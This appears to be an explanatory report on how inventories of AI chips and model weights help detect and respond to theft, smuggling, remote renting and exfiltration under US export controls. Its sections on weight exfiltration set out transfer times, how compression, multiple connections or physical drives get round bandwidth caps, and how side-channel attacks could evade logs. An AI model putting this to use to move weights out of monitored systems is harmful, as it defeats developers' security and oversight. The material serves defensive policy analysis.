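# Inventories of AI chips and model weights, and how they are used to respond to theft

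## What AI chips and model weights are, and what counts as stealing them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with an advanced model's weights and enough chips can run the model, so both are worth stealing. Firms and governments keep inventories, which are lists of some of the chips and weights, their locations, and the people responsible for them. No regulator is known to keep a complete inventory of either.

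What must a record of chips or weights contain to help anyone detect or respond to a theft? How much of the total stock must it cover to be of any use?

### From die to cluster

"Chip" can refer to several objects of different sizes. The smallest is the die, a piece of silicon that carries the logic circuits. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is often used as a reference point in this field. It has one logic die and five stacks of fast memory, according to IFP, a US think tank. The common version, SXM, has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts.

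NVIDIA offers the SXM version in servers with four or eight chips. Its partners build some of these servers around a ready-made board called HGX, which NVIDIA (2023) lists in four-chip and eight-chip forms. NVIDIA also sells its own eight-chip server, called DGX. Another version, the H100 NVL, is a card that fits a standard expansion slot, so a server may hold one to eight of them.

Operators stack servers in racks and cable the racks together into a cluster, so that hundreds or thousands of chips can work on one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey, equates one megawatt of data-centre power with roughly 1,000 H100s.

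A single server listed on a delivery note may contain eight chips, and an inventory that counts only servers will not show that someone has removed a chip from one of them.

### How US law measures and names the chips

US export rules define most controlled AI chips by their computing power. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set out the formula in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

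TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. BIS adds up the results for all the processing units on a chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result.

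Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that speeds up the work by skipping zeros in the data. According to a footnote in an earlier datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024), performance without sparsity is half the listed values, and BIS counts only performance without sparsity. The calculation is therefore 3,958 ÷ 2 × 8, or 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result.

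An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the main control begins. IFP describes the chip as almost ten times over the threshold, which is consistent with the lower threshold of 1,600 that BIS applies to chips with a high TPP for their die area.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) switched to case-by-case review of licences to export chips to China and Macau if the chips have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit. The H100 is below both limits, but Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026) puts it above them, perhaps because the figure with sparsity would give a TPP of nearly 31,700. An inventory with that error would place every H100 in the wrong licensing class.

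Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as US law already defines "artificial intelligence". Agencies don't have to rewrite older regulations. So the "advanced SI semiconductors" in a BIS rule of November 2026 are the AI chips of earlier rules, and anyone searching the regulations has to look for both terms. The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, so the two terms may later differ in meaning.

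### Why the weights are enough

CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes weights as the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts. They are stored as one or more files. To answer a question, software turns the text into numbers and passes them through a long series of calculations with the weights. Training, the expensive part, is finished by the time the file exists.

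Most leading developers keep the weights on machines they control and let customers send questions over the internet. This lets them watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did after it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons work. Someone who has a copy of the weights can use the model without an account, so the developer can't monitor that use or cut it off.

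Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, show roughly what a thief would gain. CBS News reports that users run them on their own hardware, where the developer can see little of what they do. Users can also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term for this kind of alteration. However, publishers of open models usually supply the code that runs them, while a thief who took only the weights of a closed model might have to reconstruct how its parts fit together.

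"Enough chips" means at least enough memory to hold the weights while the model runs. Nvidia recommends a linked pair of H100 NVL cards, with 188 gigabytes between them, for language models of up to 70 billion parameters. Larger models need more. Records of chips are therefore also relevant to stolen weights, because a thief needs chips to run them.

### Five events that people call theft

News reports and policy papers use "theft" for at least five kinds of events, some of which are not theft in the ordinary legal sense.

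The most obvious kind of theft is physically taking chips. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen* reports that thieves posing as a food transport company collected a truckload of Nvidia hardware in Oakland on 29 August that was bound for Texas. Investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County, and Oakland police received a report of the theft on 13 September. Other thieves have used force. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* (2026), citing a WIRED investigation, describes two shipments whose escort cars were knocked off the road by attackers. The total value of such thefts is less certain. NBC put thefts of computing and related gear in transit at over $100 million since June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (2026), but that sum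 includes cables, drives and routers, and NBC did not mention AI chips by name.

Diversion begins with a lawful purchase. The buyer, or someone later in the supply chain, then sends the chips to a user or country that the law or the licence does not allow. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice's Operation Gatekeeper broke up a network that had tried to smuggle at least $160 million of AI chips to China and Hong Kong. The seller in such a case may have been paid in full and may not know about the diversion. Physical theft can also supply this smuggling trade. Freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components suggest many shipments end up overseas.

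Remote renting leaves the chips where they are. A customer pays for time on a server in another country and receives the results over a network. Compute Law Blog, drawing on press reports, gives two examples:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai company, used 2,304 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by leasing server time from an Indonesian telecoms firm.
- Tencent, the Chinese internet company, signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for most of 15,000 Blackwell chips in a data centre near Osaka, through the Japanese provider Datasection.

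The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally did not treat remote access to advanced chips as an export until late 2026. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, now requires a licence when a data centre abroad will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of a group of restricted countries that includes China. Renting computing power without that licence breaks export law, even though nobody has taken anything from the data centre's owner.

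Exfiltration means copying data out of the systems where it is meant to stay. If someone exfiltrates model weights, the developer still has its own copy but no longer controls who else can use the model.

Distillation imitates a model without using its weights. Someone sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model has its own weights but reproduces some of the original's behaviour. Developers commonly distil their own models to make smaller ones, but they object when a competitor does it without permission.

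### Which of these an inventory could reveal

| Event | What the original holder has afterwards | Could an inventory reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical theft of chips | Fewer chips | Yes, when someone counts |
| Diversion | Payment for the chips | Only if the record follows the chips after the sale and someone checks it |
| Remote renting | Every chip, in its place | No, though the data centre's customer records might |
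| Exfiltration of weights | The original file, unchanged | Not by counting; a list of authorised copies can show where to look |
| Distillation | Everything | No; the evidence lies in logs of questions and answers |

Reconciliation means comparing records with what is actually present, and it works best when theft leaves an item missing. Records can also help trace an item after it is found. In Brazil, two pallets of Nvidia graphics cards disappeared from São Paulo's Guarulhos airport, and one of the cards later turned up for sale online. The seller's photographs showed its serial number, which linked the card to the missing shipment. A record of only the quantity and value of the goods would not have allowed that link. Those were gaming cards, but data-centre chips with their own serial numbers could be traced the same way.

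Diversion is harder to detect because the buyer may be real, the invoice genuine and the seller's stock list correct. A discrepancy appears only when someone asks the buyer to account for the chips.

### Inventories, registers and chains of custody

Writers on this subject often treat these three terms as equivalent, but they describe different records.

An inventory may be entirely private, such as a data centre's list of its own servers or a developer's list of the machines that hold its weights.

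A register is an inventory kept by or for an authority, to which holders must report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one in which owners of AI chips tell a central regulator what they own and where it is, with an update required for each sale. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk proposes a similar register that would also track damaged and retired chips. Without those entries, the register would not distinguish a scrapped chip from a smuggled one.

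A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who has held an item from manufacture to the present. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make the latest holder in the chain liable if a chip is diverted, which gives each company a reason to monitor the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) would extend the record to the chip's destruction and compares this record to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material.

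Suppose a distributor ships forty servers and thirty-nine reach the data centre. The data centre lists thirty-nine and finds thirty-nine, so its inventory is correct. The distributor correctly lists forty as shipped. Unlike these lists, a chain of custody would require a signature at each handover, and the last signature for the fortieth server would identify who has to explain its absence.

These registers and chains of custody are proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends starting registration at manufacture, but warns that such systems may be "symbolic rather than operational" without routine checks.

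### Who holds the records

The records that do exist lie with different parties, each of which sees part of a chip's life.

- The chip designer, such as Nvidia, knows what it has sold and to which direct customers.
- The foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, makes the dies and knows who ordered them. CSET's *A Growing Yard*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Biden-era requirement for foundries to screen incoming designs for fast memory and more than 50 billion transistors, both signs of an AI chip.
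- The server maker can record which chips went into which machine.
- Distributors, resellers and freight companies hold invoices and shipping papers.
- The data centre knows where the chips are running and who pays to use them. The November 2026 rule obliges data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to look into who owns or controls their customers.
- The model developer knows where it has stored its weights and which staff and systems can reach them.
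- The regulator has licence applications and whatever reports the law requires.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes linking the hardware records by having producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an advanced chip. This is more practical for chips than for most goods because so few factories make them. Asterisk counted fewer than two dozen facilities in the world able to produce advanced AI chips, so a register could be nearly complete when chips left the factory and lose accuracy only as they moved on.

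Detailed records can also help thieves. Cargo thieves have broken into the online accounts of freight brokers and carriers and used the manifests and shipping schedules they found to choose targets.

A model's developer creates the weights file, can copy it at almost no cost, and usually keeps the only list of where the copies are. An outside authority checking that list would have nothing equivalent to a chip foundry's output to compare it with.

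## How value and mobility decide what an inventory must record

A location record goes out of date when the item moves. Chips travel by road and air, while weights travel over a network, so their records need different fields and update schedules. Value also matters, because checking a record costs money and nobody will do it for every graphics card.

The comparison below uses a typical server with eight Nvidia B300s, which are newer data-centre chips than the H100. For weights, it uses a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte.

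| | Eight-chip B300 server | Weights of a one-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Roughly $550,000 in the US, $3 million or more in Shenzhen | No public price |
| Size | 120 to 170 kg | 1 terabyte, which fits on one drive |
| Time to move | Hours or days on the road; weeks from order to delivery | Minutes to days, depending on the connection |
| Concealment | Easy in a warehouse, harder once it is running | Easy, since an encrypted copy looks like other data |
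| Resale market | Active, with many brokers | No open market known |
| Loss of value with age | Uneven; some old chips have risen in price | Usually fast, as newer models overtake it |

### What a server is worth on each side of the border

In late November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen asked $3 million to $3.4 million for an eight-chip B300 server, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The same article gives an estimated US price of $500,000 to $600,000, since Nvidia doesn't publish the price. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which relays South China Morning Post reporting, gives US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, depending on the hardware partner. The asking price in China is therefore somewhere between 2.5 and 6 times the US price.

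Scarcity explains much of that gap. By Freedom Bunker's calculation, $3 million would rent eight B300s continuously for about six years at US rates, which is probably longer than the chips' useful life.

The Chinese price has also risen quickly, from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026) and about 22 million by the end of November. An authority that used black-market prices in 2025 to decide which goods to track would have been relying on a price that was too low by a factor of five within a year.

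### How quickly a server can leave the record behind

NVIDIA lists its DGX B300 server at 168 kg, or 207.6 kg in a crate a little over a metre high. A comparable machine from Supermicro (2026) weighs 119 kg, or 137 kg packed. Either server is too heavy for one person to carry, but a pallet truck and a van could move it. At the Shenzhen price, the DGX would be worth nearly $18,000 per kilogram.

A server that is switched off is easy to hide. Traders keep servers in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show them only after a buyer has prepaid, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. A running DGX draws 14.5 kilowatts and needs cooling air to match, so it has to be somewhere with a substantial power connection.

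The most detailed account of the journey is *倒卖B300* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). Its reporter followed brokers trying to buy servers in Hong Kong and bring them to Shenzhen. One broker visited three Hong Kong warehouses on 3 September and counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten with the H200, an improved H100. Hong Kong and Shenzhen share a border, so the last leg can take less than a day.

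The whole transaction takes longer. In August, a trader quoted delivery in 8 to 12 weeks, and a contract from September promised it in 4 to 8 weeks. The trader said that servers ordered through a main Nvidia distributor have to be switched on in a third country before they go on through Hong Kong. An inspector who visited while a server was in the third country could find it installed and working, and the record would be accurate until the server left.

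A chip record needs to show when someone last confirmed the chip was at its recorded site, as well as when it was installed. How often someone must check depends on how long a stolen chip takes to reach its buyer. Suppose checks take place every *T* days, and a server leaves its recorded site at a random time and reaches its buyer *D* days later. The chance that a check takes place after the server leaves and before it arrives is *D* ÷ *T*, or 100% if *D* is longer than *T*.

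| Time between checks | Journey of 1 day | Journey of 4 weeks | Journey of 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 week | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 3% | 93% | 100% |
| 90 days | 1% | 31% | 93% |
| 6 months | 0.5% | 15% | 46% |

These figures assume that every check finds a missing server. They also overstate how well infrequent checks work, because part of a 12-week delivery time is spent finding and buying the server, before it leaves any recorded site. A monthly check would still tell investigators roughly when a server disappeared, but it would rarely come soon enough to stop one in transit from Hong Kong. Daily visits to every data centre are impractical, so updating the record daily would require an automatic check, such as one based on signal timing.

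### How quickly weights can leave

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, which is around the size Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives for the weights of the top open models. Developers of closed models seldom publish the sizes of their models.

There are eight bits in a byte, so the shortest possible copying time is:

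time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ connection speed in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 10 gigabits per second would take 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion, or 800 seconds. Real transfers take somewhat longer because the network also carries addressing and error-checking data.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | 0.5 terabytes | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
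| 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 93 days | 185 days |

The first row shows a speed that is ordinary inside a data centre. The DGX B300 has a 10-gigabit port just for managing the machine, and its main network ports are far faster. Its chips also have 2.3 terabytes of memory, so a single smuggled server could run a 1-terabyte model. Barnett similarly writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

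### What a cap on outgoing traffic buys

A developer can't make the file much smaller without harming the model, but it can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold it. Cutting the outgoing connection from 10 gigabits to 100 megabits per second increases the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte file from 13 minutes to 22 hours. That gives staff enough time to notice the transfer and cut the connection if they are watching the traffic that day, but a weekly log review would usually come too late.

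A bandwidth cap is practical because text uses little bandwidth. At about six bytes per English word, 100 megabits per second carries roughly two million words per second. A service that sends text to customers could stay under such a limit for a long time, whereas one that generates video would soon reach it. Ordinary traffic also slows a thief. If customers' answers fill 99% of the capped connection, only 1 megabit per second is left, and copying the weights takes three months.

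Several things weaken the protection:

- The cap has to apply to everything that leaves. Ten connections with a limit of 100 megabits each would let the file out in a little over two hours.
- A thief can shrink the file first and accept a somewhat worse model. Barnett cites a 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues with the title *Aggressive compression enables LLM weight theft*. A file compressed to a tenth of its size leaves in a tenth of the time.
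- A cap does nothing about someone who carries the data out by hand. Each of the eight storage drives in a DGX B300 holds 3.84 terabytes, enough for three copies of the model.

An equipment count will show a gap if the thief takes one of the company's own drives, just as it would for a stolen chip, but not if the thief copies the weights onto a drive they brought in.

### Why counting works for chips and fails for weights

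The number of chips on site should equal the number at the last count, plus arrivals, minus any shipped out or scrapped. A data centre that began the month with 500 chips, received 64, sent 8 away for repair and scrapped 4 should have 552. If staff find 544, eight chips are missing, which is one server's worth.

Suppose a developer has a list of 60 authorised copies of a model and an intruder copies one of them. Staff who recount will still find 60, however often they count, because nothing is missing from their own machines and the 61st copy is on a machine they don't know about.

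What does change is the record of access and flow. Someone or something read the file, and if it left over a network, about a terabyte of data went out. A developer can therefore keep a balance of traffic in place of a balance of stock:

unexplained traffic = data that left − data that approved transfers account for

A developer can look for stolen model weights by comparing the data that left its network with the transfers it approved. If 40 terabytes left in a day and approved transfers account for 38.8, the remaining 1.2 terabytes is enough for a complete copy of a one-terabyte model. This method depends on how well the developer understands its normal traffic. If 3 terabytes a day often go unexplained, one more is unlikely to stand out.

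Even an accurate log has gaps. Barnett points out that weights may have left before monitoring began, and the log wouldn't show this. He also mentions that side-channel attacks, which recover data from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use, could get around unaltered logs. He considers it an unsolved problem to prove to an outsider that every copy of a model has been deleted, so when a developer records weights as deleted, others can't fully check the claim.

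The list of authorised copies still shows investigators where to look, but training makes the list long. Developers usually spread many copies of the weights across different hardware during training and save numerous checkpoints. Someone could steal the model from any of these copies or checkpoints.

### The fields each record needs

What an inventory must record depends on how the goods are owned and used, as well as how they move. A chip's owner and its user may be different companies, so a record that names only the legal owner may not show who is using the chip. Many Chinese technology firms avoid having Nvidia hardware directly on their books because they fear US sanctions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

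Chips can also change owners suddenly. Citing CNBC's interviews, Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers offered thousands of B300s after the November 2026 rule on remote access took effect. Many of those chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A large legal resale market makes it harder to tell a stolen server from a surplus one, unless the inventory records each change of owner.

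The closest thing to a rule for weights is the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI can sign. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the code calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's parameters. The code's section on serious incidents, which include the exfiltration of weights, also calls for the start and end dates of an incident, or the best approximation. A developer without traffic logs would have little basis for estimating either date.

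*AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends that developers report a model's size, training data, computing power and general architecture, along with the security standards that protect it, and that they review the registry entry twice a year. A government could use these entries to see which models exist, but they would be of little help in finding a stolen copy, because the recommended fields don't include where the copies are.

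| Record | Field | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Identity: serial numbers of the chip and its server | Chips of the same type look alike, and the number links a recovered one to a particular loss |
| Chip | Holder: the owner, and the user if different | Someone has to explain an absence |
| Chip | Site | A check needs a place to start |
| Chip | Last confirmed date | The chip left between this date and the first failed check |
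| Chip | Status: in use, in storage, in transit, under repair, sold, scrapped or missing | Separates a lawful absence from a suspicious one |
| Weights | Version, including the checkpoint | Determines how capable the stolen model is and how serious the loss |
| Weights | Copy: a separate entry for each authorised copy | A copy on the developer's systems without an entry needs an explanation |
| Weights | Storage place | Shows which machines to isolate and examine |
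| Weights | Keys: where they are and who can use them | A thief can't read an encrypted file without its key |
| Weights | People and processes with access, and when they used it | Narrows the search to certain accounts and programs |
| Weights | Outgoing traffic: amount, time and destination | Can reveal a copy sent over the network and when it left |

The access field has to include software because automated processes load weights far more often than people do, and a thief may have taken over one of these processes without using any employee's account.

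### How value sets the threshold for chips

A record is worth keeping if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent. That yearly saving is roughly the annual chance of theft, times the item's value, times the increase in the chance of recovery that the record brings. With invented rates of a 1% chance of theft and a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of recovery, it would be worth spending up to $6,000 a year on the record for a $3 million server and up to $4 a year for a $2,000 gaming card.

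Old chips don't always lose value, so an authority that follows this reasoning and leaves out consumer cards and old data-centre chips may miss valuable hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers built around the A100, a chip then five years old, fetched up to 600,000 yuan (about $82,000), roughly triple the price of late 2025. Chinese companies were also modifying gaming cards to run AI models. According to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, which also relays the South China Morning Post, B300 servers were so scarce by December that buyers in China were turning to the H200, H100 and A100. Meanwhile the US rental price of the newer B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

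A threshold based on computing power is steadier than one based on price, because a chip's computing power doesn't change with demand. A register can also add up the computing power of small items, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does when it estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" to China through 2025. The register could use the same unit and require a holder to report once its chips reach a certain total, whatever their age.

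A threshold for total computing power has to suit the inventory's purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That might identify the sites able to train the largest models, but it would miss almost any stolen shipment of chips, as well as a single server, which is enough to run many stolen models.

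Thresholds set in units can also let valuable orders go uninspected. Taiwanese prosecutors quoted by 财经杂志 say the manufacturer sends staff to inspect the site when a customer orders eight or more of Supermicro's B300 servers. An order of seven would fall below that threshold but be worth about $21 million in Shenzhen.

Checking old chips less often would probably be better than dropping them from the record. Most of the expense comes from confirming where a chip is, while keeping its serial number and last known holder on file costs very little. If the price of an old chip model rises, the authority can resume frequent checks without finding out from scratch who owns the chips.

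### Why a checkpoint matters less over time

Weights, by contrast, lose commercial value because better training methods let other developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model took 100,000 chips to train, a rival might match it a year later with between about 1,700 and 33,000 chips in the same training time. As an equivalent model becomes cheaper to train, there is less reason to steal the original.

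The EU code sets such a threshold by exempting from its security commitment any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The threshold rises as open models improve, so a checkpoint that needed strict protection one year may need none the next.

A model's potential for harm doesn't fall in the same way as its commercial value. A model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack can still do so after a better one appears, although defenders may have fixed some of the weaknesses it would exploit. Early checkpoints can also lack the training that makes the finished model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that removes old checkpoints from its records because they no longer have commercial value could lose track of the versions with the fewest safeguards.

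## What governments require chip sellers and data centres to report

US export law already requires companies to record much of what belongs in a chip record, including the buyer, destination and date. Different companies and agencies keep these details in separate files for different purposes. Most of the files record the quantity of a product, so anyone using them to follow a particular chip would probably lose track of it after the first sale.

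Suppose an American seller ships 100 servers, each with eight H100s, from the United States to a data centre in Malaysia. Each of the 800 chips has a TPP of 15,832, so the shipment's aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips, is 12,665,600.

### One shipment through US law

The first records are made at the foundry, well before the chips are shipped in servers. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025) requires foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips. That presumption can be overcome if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if BIS has approved the company that packages the chip, or if the designer meets the criteria for an "authorized" designer (BIS, 2026). Section 743.9 of the export regulations sets reporting requirements for the foundries that make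 these chips (BIS, *15 CFR Part 743*).

This step mainly covers a chip's designer and type. It helps BIS notice a restricted company having its own AI chips made abroad, but it can't show which data centre will receive an H100, because nobody has sold the chip yet.

The seller then gives the product an export control classification number, or ECCN. AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. A ".z" at the end of some other ECCNs marks products that also meet the AI chip criteria. Every H100 of the same version has the same ECCN, so the number identifies a type of product. The seller keeps the ECCN in its own files, and BIS sees it when it appears in a later filing.

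If the shipment needs a licence, the exporter applies through the online system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS regulations as of August 2026, an application for AI chips must include a purchase order or equivalent contract and the total aggregated TPP of each item. BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity on the purchase order. For the Malaysian shipment, the application would include an order for 100 servers and a total of about 12.7 million TPP. The November 2026 rule amended the same part of the regulations, so an exporter has to check whether these requirements have changed.

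An export licence sets the maximum a seller can ship. If a seller licensed to export 100 eight-chip servers ships 80 and cancels the rest, the licence overstates what left the country by 160 chips.

Under licence conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026 for some less powerful chips, a seller may ship to China and Macau, in total, no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The seller needs a total for its American sales to show that it has stayed within the cap. Export rules seldom call for such a figure, and it doesn't reveal which American customers have the chips.

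When the servers leave the United States, the exporter files Electronic Export Information in the Automated Export System, a government database. The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations FTR Clarification of Filing Requirements Regarding In Transit Shipments* (2025) explains that parts of the filing are mandatory, conditional or optional. The filing includes the recipient, destination, quantity, value and any licence number. Exporters of used cars must also give each car's vehicle identification number, but the form has no equivalent field for chips.

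The Census Bureau collects the filings jointly with customs, BIS and the State Department office that controls arms exports. Confidentiality law limits who else may see an individual filing, so a data centre can't look up the filing for a second-hand server to check whether it left the United States lawfully.

The customs record also depends on the route. If a manufacturer in Taiwan built the servers and sent them straight to Malaysia, the exporter would make no US customs filing because nothing would leave an American port. US licensing rules could still apply, because a controlled foreign-made chip stays under US export law after a manufacturer puts it in a foreign-made server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. An investigator who counts exports using only the customs database can therefore miss shipments that BIS has licensed.

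Each company must also keep its own export records, generally for five years. These invoices, packing lists and contracts may be the most detailed documents, since a packing list can include serial numbers. BIS can demand them, but it must know which company to ask. It can also inspect the goods. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,786 checks after shipment in fiscal 2025, covering all kinds of controlled exports.

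### The five countries and the monthly report

Before November 2026, the Malaysian shipment would not in practice have needed a licence for its destination. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS never enforced it. The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since 19 November 2026, changed this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule followed allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, had diverted chips to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January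 2027 and details may still change.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. BIS decides applications case by case and considers how well the country's export controls work and how far the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

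A transaction is exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. In the example, a data centre owned by a Malaysian company needs the licence, but one owned by an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary doesn't. The exemption applies only if someone reports the transaction to BIS under § 743.10, a new section of the regulations.

Law firms differ on who must report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) first says that the American recipients must report each month, but later says that the exporter must. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also names the exporter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest answer, which is that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report. This covers anyone who sends the chips from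 the United States, sends them on from another country or transfers them within a country.

The summary that the Bureau of Industry and Security printed with the rule mentions "certain reporting requirements" but does not identify who must report. However, an older section of the same part of the regulations, in the version the Bureau published in April 2026, defines "you" as the exporter throughout that part. The party that supplies the chips therefore almost certainly has to report, and Katten's first line is probably a mistake. An American data centre operator that passes its chips to someone else, and so becomes a supplier, would then have to report the transfer.

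The report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. National Law Review lists the fields:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the ECCN, down to the paragraph
- the product name and stock-keeping unit, or SKU, which is a seller's code for a type of product
- TPP
- quantity
- the date of the transaction

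These monthly reports are closer to a register than anything else in US chip controls, because they link a quantity of chips to a company, its parent and a destination. The TPP field can also show whether "100" means 100 chips or 100 servers, because a server with eight H100s has eight times the TPP of one chip. The reports don't list serial numbers, so if police later found an H100 server in Shenzhen, the reports could show which companies had received that model but not which of them had received that server.

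The reports may reach BIS too late to stop a server from being smuggled. A server sold on 1 December 2026 need not be reported until 4 January 2027, the first business day of the new year, and by then it could have been moved from Hong Kong to Shenzhen. The reports are more useful for spotting patterns, such as a small company buying far more chips than its data centre could house.

The new reporting duty adds to an older one. Exporters already report some sales of sensitive goods under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries to coordinate their export controls. They give the number of units and the export control classification number (ECCN), but the Bureau of Industry and Security text excludes reexports. If a server went from the United States to Singapore and then on to Malaysia, these reports would not cover the second shipment.

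| Record | Who makes it | Who can see it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry report | The foundry | BIS | The designer and the type of chip |
| Classification | The seller | The seller, and BIS when it appears in a filing | The type of product |
| Licence application | The exporter | BIS and the agencies that review licences | Order quantity and total TPP |
| Customs filing | The exporter or its agent | Census Bureau, customs, BIS and the State Department | Quantity, value and recipient |
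| Monthly report | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | BIS | Product, quantity, TPP, companies and destination |
| Company files | Each party | The company, and BIS on request | Sometimes individual serial numbers |

### What data centres must know about their customers

The second half of the November rule covers how chips are used after they arrive. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in restricted countries. These are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of them.

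Twelve million divided by 15,832 is just under 758, so it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
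| B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

This is a small amount for a large data centre. At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, 758 of them need about three-quarters of a megawatt, whereas BIS guidance from May 2025 asked exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If the 2,304 Blackwell chips that INF Tech leased in Indonesia were B200s, they would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. On the same assumption, the 15,000 chips near Osaka, most of which Tencent contracted to use, would total 540 million TPP.

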